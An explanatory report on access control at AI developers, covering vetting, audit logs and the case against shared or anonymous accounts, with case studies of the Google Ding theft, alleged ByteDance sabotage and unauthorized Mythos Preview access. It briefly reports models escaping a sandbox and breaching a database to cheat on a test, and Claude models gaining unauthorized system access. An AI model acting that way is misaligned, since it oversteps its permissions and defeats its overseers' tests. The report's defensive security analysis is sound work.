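# Access control for AI development environments: vetting researchers, logging activity, and prohibiting shared or anonymous accounts

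## What is being protected, from whom, and by which three rules

Access control is the practice of deciding who may use a computer system and for what. At a company that builds large AI models, it matters most in the development environment, which is the computers, code, data and models that staff use to build and test systems before release. Three rules apply there. The company checks people before it gives them access and again afterwards (vetting). It keeps a protected record of which account did what, to which object and when (an audit log). It also gives each person an account that nobody else uses, which excludes shared accounts, where several people use one login, and anonymous accounts, which the company cannot tie to a known person.

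Banks and intelligence agencies have used versions of these rules for decades. AI developers differ from them in what they protect, and some of those assets are much easier to steal or damage than others.

### What a development environment holds

Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. RAND (2024), a US research organization, singled out weights because they are the product of the data, computing power and refinements of method that make a model expensive. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the structure that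 engineers choose before training, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The cost figures describe models from 2023 and are out of date, but theft is still attractive because using a stolen model costs far less than making one.

The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, so copying them takes time and bandwidth, which gives a security team a chance to notice. Most staff only need answers from the model and never need to read the file, so the developer can put the weights behind an interface that returns answers and does not allow copying.

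Research findings are much harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a training recipe or a new way to clean data. One finding can be in the training code, written in a design document and remembered by a dozen engineers. Some findings can be explained in a few sentences, and experts at the RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Such ideas are very valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, improvements in method halved the computing power that a language model needed for a given performance.

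Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately. Stolen findings are useful only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to apply them, but that thief can apply them to every model they train from then on. A criminal group would probably prefer the weights, while a rival developer or a government with its own laboratories might well prefer the findings.

Access controls also protect models that the public has not seen. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organization that developed it, and they expect the most advanced systems to exist there first. For example, staff at the US developer Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April (Delaney,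 Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for longer, roughly six months, before its launch.

During those weeks, outsiders cannot test the model, but staff may already be using it on the company's own code and security systems. An ordinary employee login could therefore give someone capabilities that nobody outside the company has. In this case, Anthropic did not plan to put the model on general sale even after the announcement. It judged the model too dangerous to sell because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own.

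Helpful-only models, which lack the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, make the problem worse. Developers have a good reason to build them, because refusals during a safety test hide what a model could do. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model helps people with virology protocols. The same version would help an employee with bad intentions. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how much such a model can do. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that models without guardrails, one of them unreleased, had escaped from a sandbox (a computing environment cut off from other systems) during a test of hacking ability and had broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the models did this to cheat on the test. A person who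 could direct them could have used the same abilities for their own purposes.

This argument has a limit, which Delaney and colleagues build into their method by counting only an internal model's margin over models anyone can already use. An internal model that is no better than its public rivals and has the same filters adds little to what a malicious employee could do from home. An internal model is also not necessarily easier to steal than a released one.

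### Insiders and the harm they can do

An insider is an employee, contractor or partner who holds legitimate access. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, start from the US government's definition, under which the insider does harm with that access "wittingly or unwittingly". A careless engineer counts as well as a spy. Their examples show how little the usual picture of a break-in applies. Robert Hanssen, a senior official at the FBI, passed counterintelligence to a foreign state from a job that entitled him to read it. Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, used his administrative access to shut the city out of parts of its own network. (Pistillo and colleagues go on to argue that AI models with access to sensitive systems are insiders too.)

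Delaney and colleagues sort the possible damage at an AI developer into theft, misuse and sabotage. Theft, the most familiar kind, is when an insider copies model weights or takes a research finding out of the company. Misuse is when an insider has an unreleased or helpful-only model assist with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, which can be done without moving any files out of the company. Sabotage requires permission to make changes. Someone who can edit training code, training data or safety tests can corrupt the next model, or make a dangerous one pass the safety tests. Delaney and colleagues warn that such changes may compound over time and be hard to find.

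Outside attackers are a concern here mainly because they can act through insiders. A foreign intelligence service can recruit or coerce an employee, or trick one into giving up a login.

### Identification, authentication, authorization, logging

Every use of a computer system involves four operations. Identification is a claim about who someone is, typically a username. Authentication tests that claim. Authorization determines what the person may do, and logging records what they did. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, covers them in this order, with auditing as the fourth.

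Official texts sometimes confuse identification with authentication. NIST's *An Introduction to Information Security* (2017) defines identification as verifying an identity, which is actually authentication. The *Guide to Understanding I&A*, an older US government manual, more clearly defines identification as only a statement of who the user is. The distinction matters because anyone can make that statement, whether or not it is true.

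Each operation depends on the one before. A system cannot test a claim of identity until a user makes one, and if it skips the test, it gives permissions to anyone who types the right name. Logging depends on both authentication and authorization. The entry "account 4417 copied a file" can be traced to a person only if authentication was sound, and it can be recognized as a violation only if someone has decided what that account may copy. Authorization also has to keep users from editing the log.

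The three rules attach to this chain at different points. Vetting comes before it and connects the claimed name to a real person with a known record. Personal accounts ensure that each claim of identity refers to only one person. The audit log comes at the end, so every weakness earlier in the chain also weakens the log.

### One researcher, from hiring to departure

Joan Petrie is an invented researcher who joins an invented AI developer to test models for dangerous abilities.

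Before a researcher starts, the company vets her. This includes identity proofing, the stage in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) at which an applicant supplies evidence of who she is. The company also checks her past employers, outside business interests, and links to rivals or governments. If it skips vetting, its other controls may work as designed for an impostor, and the log will accurately record her activity under a false name. Delaney and colleagues grant that even world-class personnel security cannot remove the risk, since foreign agents are hard to catch. People also change after hiring, which is why the US government vets its cleared staff continuously.

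Her manager then assigns her a role under the principle of least privilege, which gives an account only the access its present task needs. Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access to internal models based on necessity and, potentially, security clearance. A developer might separate the rights to send questions to a model, train it further, and reach its weights. Petrie gets the first. This step depends on the personal-account rule, because the role is tied to an account and the account to her, and on vetting, because the higher tiers may require a deeper check. Without roles, access depends entirely on the hiring decision, and one bad hire can reach every model the company has.

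On her first day Petrie receives a hardware key, a small device that holds a cryptographic secret and answers a fresh challenge at each login without revealing the secret. NIST lists four kinds of proof of identity: something a person knows, has, is or does. Petrie could tell a colleague a password, which is something she knows, and keep using it herself, but she can't use the key while someone else has it. The key therefore directly supports the personal-account rule, whereas a login with a shared password would prove only that the user was somebody in the group. The key doesn't prevent another problem NIST describes, in which a user walks away from a terminal while still logged on and someone else sits down at it. Automatic locking and repeated authentication reduce that risk but don't eliminate it.

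A month later Petrie needs the helpful-only version of an unreleased model, to test whether it gives real help with a virus protocol. She files a request naming the model, her purpose and an end date. Logging begins with this request, before she uses the model. Without a stated purpose for comparison, a reviewer who later found four hundred questions about pathogens under her account could not tell whether she was planning an attack or doing her job.

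Someone outside Petrie's team reads her request, confirms that her vetting is current, and grants access for two weeks. Security frameworks use the term "two-party authorization" for sensitive actions that need a second person's approval. This step vets Petrie again for a single task. It also depends on personal accounts, because she could approve her own request if she and the approver could use the same login. Without this step, anyone could widen their own role, and least privilege would soon break down.

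The audit log records the account, the model, the time, and perhaps every question and answer in the session. The company keeps the log where neither Petrie nor the administrators of her systems can alter it. Without the log, the company would know that Petrie had access but not what she did with it. NIST describes two ways to use such records. An organization can keep them like an insurance policy, unread until something goes wrong, or use them in daily operations to check that nobody has harmed the system. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report which interactions they log and whether they search the logs for unusual patterns. A developer could log interactions without anyone reading the logs.

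When Petrie resigns, the company closes her account on every system the same day and takes back the key. Covering every system is hard in a large firm, and Booth and colleagues list SCIM, a standard for automatically creating, updating and revoking identities across many systems. The personal-account rule makes a clean removal possible, because with a shared login the company would have to change the credentials for everyone who stays. A forgotten account becomes close to anonymous, since it still grants access but the name on it no longer indicates who is using it. Closing Petrie's accounts cannot remove what she remembers, such as a training method short enough to state in three sentences.

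### Preventing, detecting and attributing

Incidents test these rules on prevention, detection and attribution, and a set of controls can pass one test and fail the others. Prevention means the harmful act does not happen, because the system refused it or the person never got in. Detection means someone at the company learns of the act. Attribution means establishing which person did it.

Suppose Petrie has turned against her employer. If she tries to copy the weights, the system blocks her because her role does not include access to them, and it logs the attempt under her name. The controls pass all three tests, provided someone reads the log entry. If she photographs a design document on her screen, nothing stops her. The log shows that she opened the document, which her work required, but does not record the photograph. If the contents turn up at a competitor, the log can only narrow the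 search to the people who had opened the document.

In a case of sabotage, Petrie edits a safety test she is authorized to edit, so that it misses a dangerous ability. The record shows her name and the date, so tracing the change to her would take five minutes, but nobody has a reason to look until the test comes under suspicion, which may take a year. In another case, a colleague finds her terminal unlocked and uses it to question the helpful-only model about a cyberattack. The monitoring software raises an alarm within the hour, but the log shows Petrie's name, so the company investigates an innocent person.

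Vetting contributes mainly to prevention, and its success is hard to measure because nobody can count the spies it deterred from applying. A log cannot stop anyone by itself, but it may deter a person who expects to be identified. Personal accounts support attribution most directly. They also help with prevention, because a system can give one employee access to a model and deny it to another only if it can tell them apart.

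The timing of detection also matters. The FBI identified Hanssen only after he had concealed his spying for decades. With model weights, there is far less time for detection to be useful, because a thief can run a copied model as soon as the transfer is complete.

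## Theft at Google and alleged sabotage at ByteDance

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential company files to a personal account on 21 May 2022. Google discovered the uploads in late December 2023, about nineteen months later. At his criminal trial, members of Google's security staff had to explain in public why they had missed him.

### What Ding could reach and what he copied

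Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centers. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he developed software that improved the efficiency of GPUs, the chips that do much of the computing in AI training. He was authorized to access confidential information about the hardware, the software that managed it and the AI models that ran on it, so he didn't need to break into a system or borrow a colleague's login.

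The trade secrets in the case described how to build the machines that train models, and did not include model weights. The US Department of Justice's statement on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, lists the design of Google's own AI chips (tensor processing units, or TPUs), the software through which chips communicate, and the software that coordinates thousands of them as one supercomputer. Prosecutors argued that the documents would let Ding skip much of the design work for such a machine. Steve Novak, an expert for the defense, testified that he found it very implausible that anyone could replicate the system from the documents.

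The alleged number of files grew as the case went on. The first indictment cited more than 500, and the second, announced in the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, cited more than 1,000. By the trial, the alleged total was over 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages, and prosecutors claimed 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

According to The Wire China, the news outlet with the most detailed account of the trial, Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to his personal Google Drive. He uploaded 129 files on the first day. After two more rounds in the following months, the total was close to 600.

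Google had controls that should have helped. Every employee logged in to a work account with two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of the password), and the company logged file transfers to services such as Google Drive. It also ran software to detect confidential data leaving the company. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that Ding's copying removed the details this software relied on, such as the author's identifier and the folder a document came from. So although the log recorded each upload under Ding's name, nothing in the entries marked the files as confidential.

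Google's witnesses also pointed to the volume of records. The company's software logged six million uploads and downloads a day. If the rate was similar while Ding was copying, his 1,200 or so documents were among roughly two billion events. No team can read that many, so plans such as Anthropic's to record all essential AI development work depend on automated analysis. But the volume is only part of the explanation, because a program can count the files an account sends to personal storage without understanding them, and 129 in a day is a lot for almost anyone. A rule based on that count would produce false alarms, and Google would have had to pay people to check them.

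The two sides disagreed about how many people could open the files Ding copied. Prosecutors alleged that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), Ding's lawyers replied that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. They also argued that Google labeled confidential material incoherently. This mattered because the law requires a company to take reasonable measures to protect a trade secret, and the jury evidently thought Google's were reasonable.

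Tighter access might not have stopped Ding, since he needed much of this material for his work. It would have mattered more if he had photographed his screen instead of uploading files under his own name. Investigators might then have had to work from the list of people who had opened the documents, which could have been very long without tighter access.

### Three weeks in December

Google noticed when Ding uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023. Some contained information about Google employees, and the security team suspected that he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. On 8 December an investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video call. Ding said he had saved the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed an affidavit stating that he had destroyed all copies of non-public Google information outside his work, and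 Fuller closed the case.

Ding took the call from China, where it was one in the morning. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. By then Ding had worked for two Chinese startups without telling Google. He accepted a post as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Beijing company, in 2022, and founded his own company, Zhisuan, in 2023 to sell software for large clusters of AI chips.

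Records of his earlier uploads already existed on the day of that call. Google found them three weeks later by searching his network history, and Fuller could have done the same. Searching one employee's uploads over two years is a much smaller job than watching six million events a day across a whole company. The monitoring had worked, at least for the 66 files, but the investigation failed because it relied on the suspect's own explanation. According to the Justice Department, Ding downloaded the trade secrets from his personal account to his personal computer later that month, after swearing that he had no copies.

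An outside tip exposed Ding. On 24 November, he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing at an event run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup program. One of his slides advertised his experience with Google's computing platform. Someone whose identity is not public told Google about the presentation in late December, two or three days after Ding had resigned. Google suspended his network access within about an hour. The next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge, tried repeatedly to log in, and deleted thousands of PDFs from his laptop before Google locked it remotely.

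The laptop's activity log recorded the deletion, and the FBI later found more than 500 of the files in Ding's personal account. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was booked to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

### The lent badge

While Ding was in China that December, someone else used his entry badge. Prosecutors alleged in the indictment that Google's investigators discovered this from camera footage of his building's entrance, which showed another employee scanning the badge. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, this was meant to make it look as though Ding was working in his US office.

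The trial confirmed the allegation. The other employee, an intern, testified that Ding had asked her to swipe his badge from time to time. He had not told her that he was raising money for a startup. She added that employees often swiped badges for one another after Google introduced its return-to-office policy in 2023. If she was right, Google's door records were unreliable for many employees who were only hiding their absence from the office.

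The badge reader correctly recorded that Ding's badge had opened a particular door at a particular time. The mistake was to interpret this entry as "Ding entered the building", because the reader can check whether a badge is valid but not whether the person using it is its owner. Any conclusion based on that interpretation repeats the mistake. A manager counting office days would credit Ding with days he spent in Beijing. If a prototype chip had disappeared from the building that afternoon, investigators would have listed Ding among the people inside, and he would have had to prove he was abroad.

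Lending a badge is therefore like sharing an account. A badge, like a hardware key, is hard to share only while its owner needs it. An employee who is abroad doesn't need to open an office door in California, but Ding still needed his login and kept it.

Google also had a control meant for nearly this situation. The company combined badge times with the IP addresses of employee logins (an IP address identifies an internet connection and usually indicates its country). If an employee's account connected from one place while their badge opened a door in another, the system was supposed to alert the security team. The lent badge should have exposed Ding, because its swipes created a door record that contradicted his login. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch.

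The description of this control comes from the indictment. Prosecutors had a reason to present Google's security as careful, because they had to show that Google had taken reasonable steps to protect its secrets. Their description indicates how the system was designed to work, but not whether it worked on a given day in December. A company can only find that out by testing, for example by having an employee deliberately lend out a badge and checking whether an alert follows.

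The camera succeeded because it recorded a face, which Ding could not lend. But nobody looked at the footage until the tip arrived.

### Conviction, partial acquittal and appeals

A federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 on all fourteen counts, seven of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The intended beneficiary in theft of trade secrets can be anyone other than the owner.

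Judge Vince Chhabria let the theft convictions stand but acquitted Ding of espionage in August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that he saw no indication that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding hoped to make money from the government. Google's logs were precise enough to convict Ding of theft, but their precision also helped him against the more serious espionage charge. They placed the charged thefts between May 2022 and April 2023, while the evidence that he was courting state-controlled customers came from September 2023 onward. Prosecutors tried to connect the two by pointing to his download of the files in December 2023. Chhabria was unconvinced. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges* reports that he told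 prosecutors at a hearing that they had never linked the later intent to the theft.

*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 Judge Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Prosecutors had asked for almost six years and the defense for home confinement. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" (quoted in Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*).

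Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and that the State Department imposed sanctions on 19 October on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. Prosecutors alleged that Ding transferred seven percent of Zhisuan to MiraclePlus in return for investment, but MiraclePlus denies ever investing in the company.

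Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding passed the files to anyone else, a point his lawyers emphasized. Google lost control of the documents, but nobody has shown that a competitor gained from them.

### The intern at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, says a former intern damaged its AI training but took nothing. Almost all the details come from the company.

In October 2024, rumors spread on Chinese social media that an intern had badly damaged ByteDance's work on a large language model. Chen reports in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* that the company responded by saying it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with model training. ByteDance denied that the damage was as large as rumored. According to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*, the rumors claimed losses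 of millions of dollars involving thousands of GPUs.

A month later it emerged that ByteDance was suing the intern. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports the company's allegation that the intern, a doctoral student surnamed Tian, tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. ByteDance claims that this disrupted a research project in the team that develops technology for its commercial business, but that official projects and the rest of the business were unaffected. It wants 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) reports that Chinese companies often end up in court with employees, but that a suit against an intern for such a large sum is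 unusual. ByteDance declined to comment on the suit.

ByteDance had reasons to play down the damage in October, when the rumors could have alarmed customers, and to emphasize it in court a month later. Its claims do not necessarily conflict, because computing time is expensive. At an illustrative price of two dollars per GPU per hour, $1.1 million pays for a thousand GPUs for about 23 days. Someone who spoiled a research team's training runs over two months could waste that much computing time without affecting any product.

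Tian's response to the suit and the suit's outcome remain unclear. The last confirmed development is that the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted the case in November 2024. Acceptance means only that the court will hear the claim, so the tampering, the motive and the cost are still allegations.

### What each kind of harm leaves behind

Someone who steals files has to store the copies somewhere. In Ding's case, investigators had the upload log, the files in his personal account, and Google's originals for comparison. They could reconstruct nearly everything he had taken, even nineteen months after the first upload.

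A saboteur can alter code without copying it or moving it off the company's own machines. Engineers change code there every day, and the result of the sabotage may look like an ordinary bug. Training runs also fail because of broken chips, corrupt data and honest mistakes.

Suppose that a training job has run well for a week when an engineer's colleague secretly multiplies its learning rate by ten. The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the weights, and the model's error, which should fall during training, starts to climb. The engineer in charge may well spend days looking for a fault in the data. A record of file transfers, which was so useful against Ding, would contain nothing relevant.

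She needs a record of each job as it ran, including the code version, settings, data and machines, so she can compare the last good run with the first bad one. If five things differ, she restores them one at a time, rerunning the job after each. If the error falls when she restores the learning rate, that change was the cause, and the code history shows which account made it. If the whole team shares that account, the history doesn't show which person made the change.

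The history of code changes also has gaps, because it includes only the changes that engineers submit through the proper system. Someone with enough permissions can edit a file directly on a machine in the cluster, or interrupt another person's job, without creating an entry. To record these actions, a company has to log the commands people run on the machines. It can also compute a fingerprint of the code when a job starts and compare it with the approved version's fingerprint, since even a small edit changes the fingerprint.

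Intent is harder to prove for sabotage too. Adding a zero to a setting is a common mistake, and a log showing who did it is not enough to prove that they meant to. Investigators would have to look for a pattern, such as one account repeatedly changing other people's jobs and reversing each change after the job fails. Ding left far more evidence of his intentions. Besides the lent badge, prosecutors presented an email account that they said he had set up to pose as a Google vice president and recommend himself to MiraclePlus. His lawyers conceded that he had copied the notes but disputed what he meant to do with them.

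By ByteDance's dates, the company dismissed the intern within about three months of the first alleged tampering, compared with nineteen months at Google. Researchers whose jobs keep failing have good reason to look for the cause, whereas copying a document leaves the original in place and disrupts nobody's work. But a more careful saboteur could make a model slightly worse without breaking anything, and nobody might investigate, so the shorter time at ByteDance doesn't show that sabotage is easier to catch.

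### What vetting could have shown

When Google hired Ding in 2019, he had a degree from Dalian, a master's from the University of Southern California, and experience at two established American chip-design firms, Marvell and Cadence. According to The Wire China, his contact with a recruiter in China began in August 2020, fifteen months after he started at Google. Rongshu approached him in 2022. Even an excellent background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing wrong, because the misconduct came later. It would have shown that he was a Chinese citizen, but so were many engineers who never stole anything, and the judge found too little evidence that Ding had acted for the Chinese government.

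A background check could not have revealed the alleged motive at ByteDance either, since the motive arose from a dispute over resources during the internship. None of the company's published claims concern Tian's conduct before he arrived. Limits on what an intern can change alone would have been more useful. If changes to training code require two-party authorization, a saboteur has to get past a reviewer or bypass the review. Reviewers miss some bugs, so they would also miss some sabotage that looks like a bug.

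Checks after hiring had a much better chance of catching Ding. He spent almost five months in China from October 2022, partly in meetings with investors. A year later he incorporated a company there. Google's employment agreement prohibited outside work related to its business, and the company told employees to report remote work from abroad, but both rules relied on Ding to report himself.

Searching for every employee's outside companies and public appearances would be intrusive and would turn up many people who merely share an employee's name. The search is much easier to justify for someone the security team is already questioning. MiraclePlus published Ding's biography, including his work at Google, the day after his presentation in Beijing. The biography had been public for nearly two weeks when Fuller asked Ding whether he had another job.

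## The unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access

In April 2026, a small group of people, whose names are not public, reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased Anthropic model, through access that the company had given to a contractor. Linwei Ding, by contrast, took Google's files under his own login, so Google could identify him once it searched its records.

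### The intended users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing. These organizations were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. Tech Brew (2026) counted a little over 40 of them. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* lists Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia among them.

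*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of employees at the forty organizations probably had access. For example, if 5,000 people have access and each has a one-in-5,000 chance of lending it to a friend in a given month, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 63 percent.

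But the group reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's outside vendors, not through a Glasswing partner. Anthropic uses a small number of these vendors to help develop its models, according to CBS News.

### What Bloomberg reported and what Anthropic confirmed

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the access on 21 April, relying on documents and one unnamed person. The person said that a handful of users in a private online forum had gained access on launch day and had used the model regularly since then. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. The demonstration is good evidence that somebody outside the program had a working connection to the model, but much weaker evidence of how they got it. The public explanation of how they got it depends mostly on the source's word.

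The forum was a private Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. Before the launch, Fortune had already revealed that Mythos existed, because Anthropic had left details of it in a publicly accessible database. Hackers had also stolen data from Mercor, an AI training startup, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the group used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the new model was. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, which gave the group a means of access.

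On 22 April, Anthropic told CBS News that it was looking into a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. It said it had detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems. It did not confirm that the access had happened, identify the vendor or say how many people were involved.

If Bloomberg's source was right, the access lasted at least two weeks. On 23 April Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the group still had access. The date Anthropic ended it is not public, and the company does not appear to have published the results of its investigation. Anthropic's 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes that followed different incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests.

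No public evidence suggests that Anthropic or the vendor noticed the group before Bloomberg did. Google's discovery of Ding's thefts also depended on an outsider, who had seen a public presentation, whereas the discovery of this group depended on someone close to it talking to a journalist.

The group reportedly asked the model only for harmless things, such as the simple websites mentioned in The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the group did this to keep Anthropic from noticing. If so, the choice made sense, because monitoring that looks for dangerous questions cannot catch a user who asks none.

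Lindner told Fortune that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence for this guess, though an intelligence service could presumably have found the same opening.

### Whose login it was

News outlets disagree about the contractor's part. The Decoder and SiliconANGLE both report that the group used the credentials of the member who worked for the contractor. Tom's Hardware has that worker opening the model to "colleagues", which may be a loose description of the other forum members. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) reports that the group exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging to authorized contractors. (An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request, and anyone who has the string can use it.)

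All of these outlets credit Bloomberg. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces a passage of Bloomberg's report. The passage refers to access "the person had" as a worker at a contractor and does not mention shared accounts, so the shared-account claim is unconfirmed. The phrase "the person had" also suggests that Bloomberg's source may be the contractor's worker. If so, the source had a personal interest in presenting the group as harmless.

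The disagreement matters to an investigator because a personal login would lead to the worker, who could identify the others, whereas a login shared among contractors would lead only to a list of staff. Either way, the account became shared as soon as a second person used it, whatever the vendor's policy was.

Personal accounts alone would not have prevented the incident. The group reportedly had to guess where the model was, so the worker had probably not been told its location and probably did not need the model for work. The credentials still gave access to it. If this account is right, the model's protection depended partly on people not knowing its address. The worker could have used Mythos through a personal login, without the group. Permissions for each model would have blocked both the worker and the group, so the case supports least privilege at least as strongly as it supports a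 ban on sharing.

### Twelve people and one login

A hypothetical example shows how a shared account affects an investigation. A firm tests unreleased models for an AI developer, and its twelve testers all log in as "eval-team". At 02:40 one Sunday, someone uses the account to plan an attack on a water company. The developer finds the conversation on Monday and calls the firm.

The log contains the account name, the time and the questions, but it doesn't identify which of the twelve people who know the password logged in. The firm's shift records show that four testers were working that night, which makes them the most likely suspects, but the other eight could have logged in from home. Each of the four can blame the other three, and the firm has no record showing which person used the account.

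Now suppose that each tester has a personal account and a hardware key, and the log shows the account of one tester, Marek Dolan. Investigators know whom to question and which laptop to examine, but they can't yet conclude that Dolan did it. After a login, the service gives the user's browser a session token, a temporary pass that keeps the user from having to log in again with every click. Malicious software on Dolan's laptop could copy the token, and a stranger could then continue his session from another computer without the key.

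*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence institute RUSI, cites a token theft at Salesloft, whose chatbot connects to customers' accounts at the software company Salesforce. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen the chatbot's tokens and used them to extract large volumes of customer data.

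The firm can reduce this risk by making tokens expire quickly, tying each one to a single device, or asking for the key again before a sensitive request. Investigators can also check whether the requests came from Dolan's laptop and his usual internet connection. They might still be unable to establish who was typing, but they have specific evidence to look for, which they did not have when twelve people shared one account.

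### Deterrence, detection and removal

Shared accounts may also make people less reluctant to misuse their access. A tester who logs in as eval-team knows that eleven colleagues would also fall under suspicion, while a tester with a personal account would be the only suspect. This is probably the weakest part of the case against sharing, because nobody can count the misuse that personal logins deter. They did not deter Ding, who uploaded 129 files under his own name on the first day.

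Suppose each of the twelve testers sends the model about 50 requests a day, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) of 15. One of them starts sending 100 extra requests a day to collect the model's answers for a competitor. On a personal account, that increase is 100/15, or about 6.7 standard deviations above normal, which would trigger almost any alarm.

The shared account averages 600 requests a day. If the testers' workloads vary independently, its standard deviation is 15 × √12, or about 52, so the same 100 extra requests are only 1.9 standard deviations above normal. A day that busy occurs by chance about once in 36 days, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch the tester would also produce about ten false alarms a year.

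Login times and locations also become less informative when people share an account. One person has to sleep and can be in only one city at a time. Google relied on the limit on location when it checked badge swipes against login locations. Twelve people on different shifts can keep an account active at all hours and from several places without anyone doing anything wrong.

Whether the account was shared may have mattered in the Mythos case, where the questions reportedly looked innocent. Several Discord users might have produced simultaneous sessions from unfamiliar locations, which would be unusual on one worker's personal account but could have looked like normal use on an account shared by a contractor's whole team. It is not publicly known whether anyone at Anthropic or the vendor was checking for such sessions.

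Shared accounts also make it hard to remove one person's access. When a tester leaves the invented firm, someone has to change the password, give the new one to the eleven who remain, and update every program that stores it. If testers stay two years on average, a team of twelve loses six people a year, so the firm has to change the password about every two months. It will be tempted to delay. If it does, the former tester still has a working login, and their use of it is hard to notice because the account is expected to be busy.

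On the Monday after the water company conversation, the developer faces the same problem, now more urgent. The developer can either close the eval-team account and stop all the testing, or leave it open and let the culprit keep using it.

Sharing an account also weakens least privilege and vetting. If one of twelve testers sharing an account needs the helpful-only model, the other eleven get access to it as well. Even if the developer has vetted all twelve, one of them could give the password to a friend it has not vetted.

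Anonymous accounts do not have all of these problems. If an unnamed account has only one user, its activity still shows that person's pattern of use, and the operator can close it without disturbing anyone else. But the operator can't vet the person beforehand or question them afterwards, and may not recognize them if they open another account. The Discord users were anonymous in this sense even if the account was in a contractor's name.

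People share logins for ordinary reasons. A new tester may wait a week for an account, or a colleague may need to take over a long test at the end of a shift. Google employees swiped one another's badges to get around an office attendance rule, according to an intern's testimony. People are likely to get around a ban on sharing logins too if getting their own account is slow.

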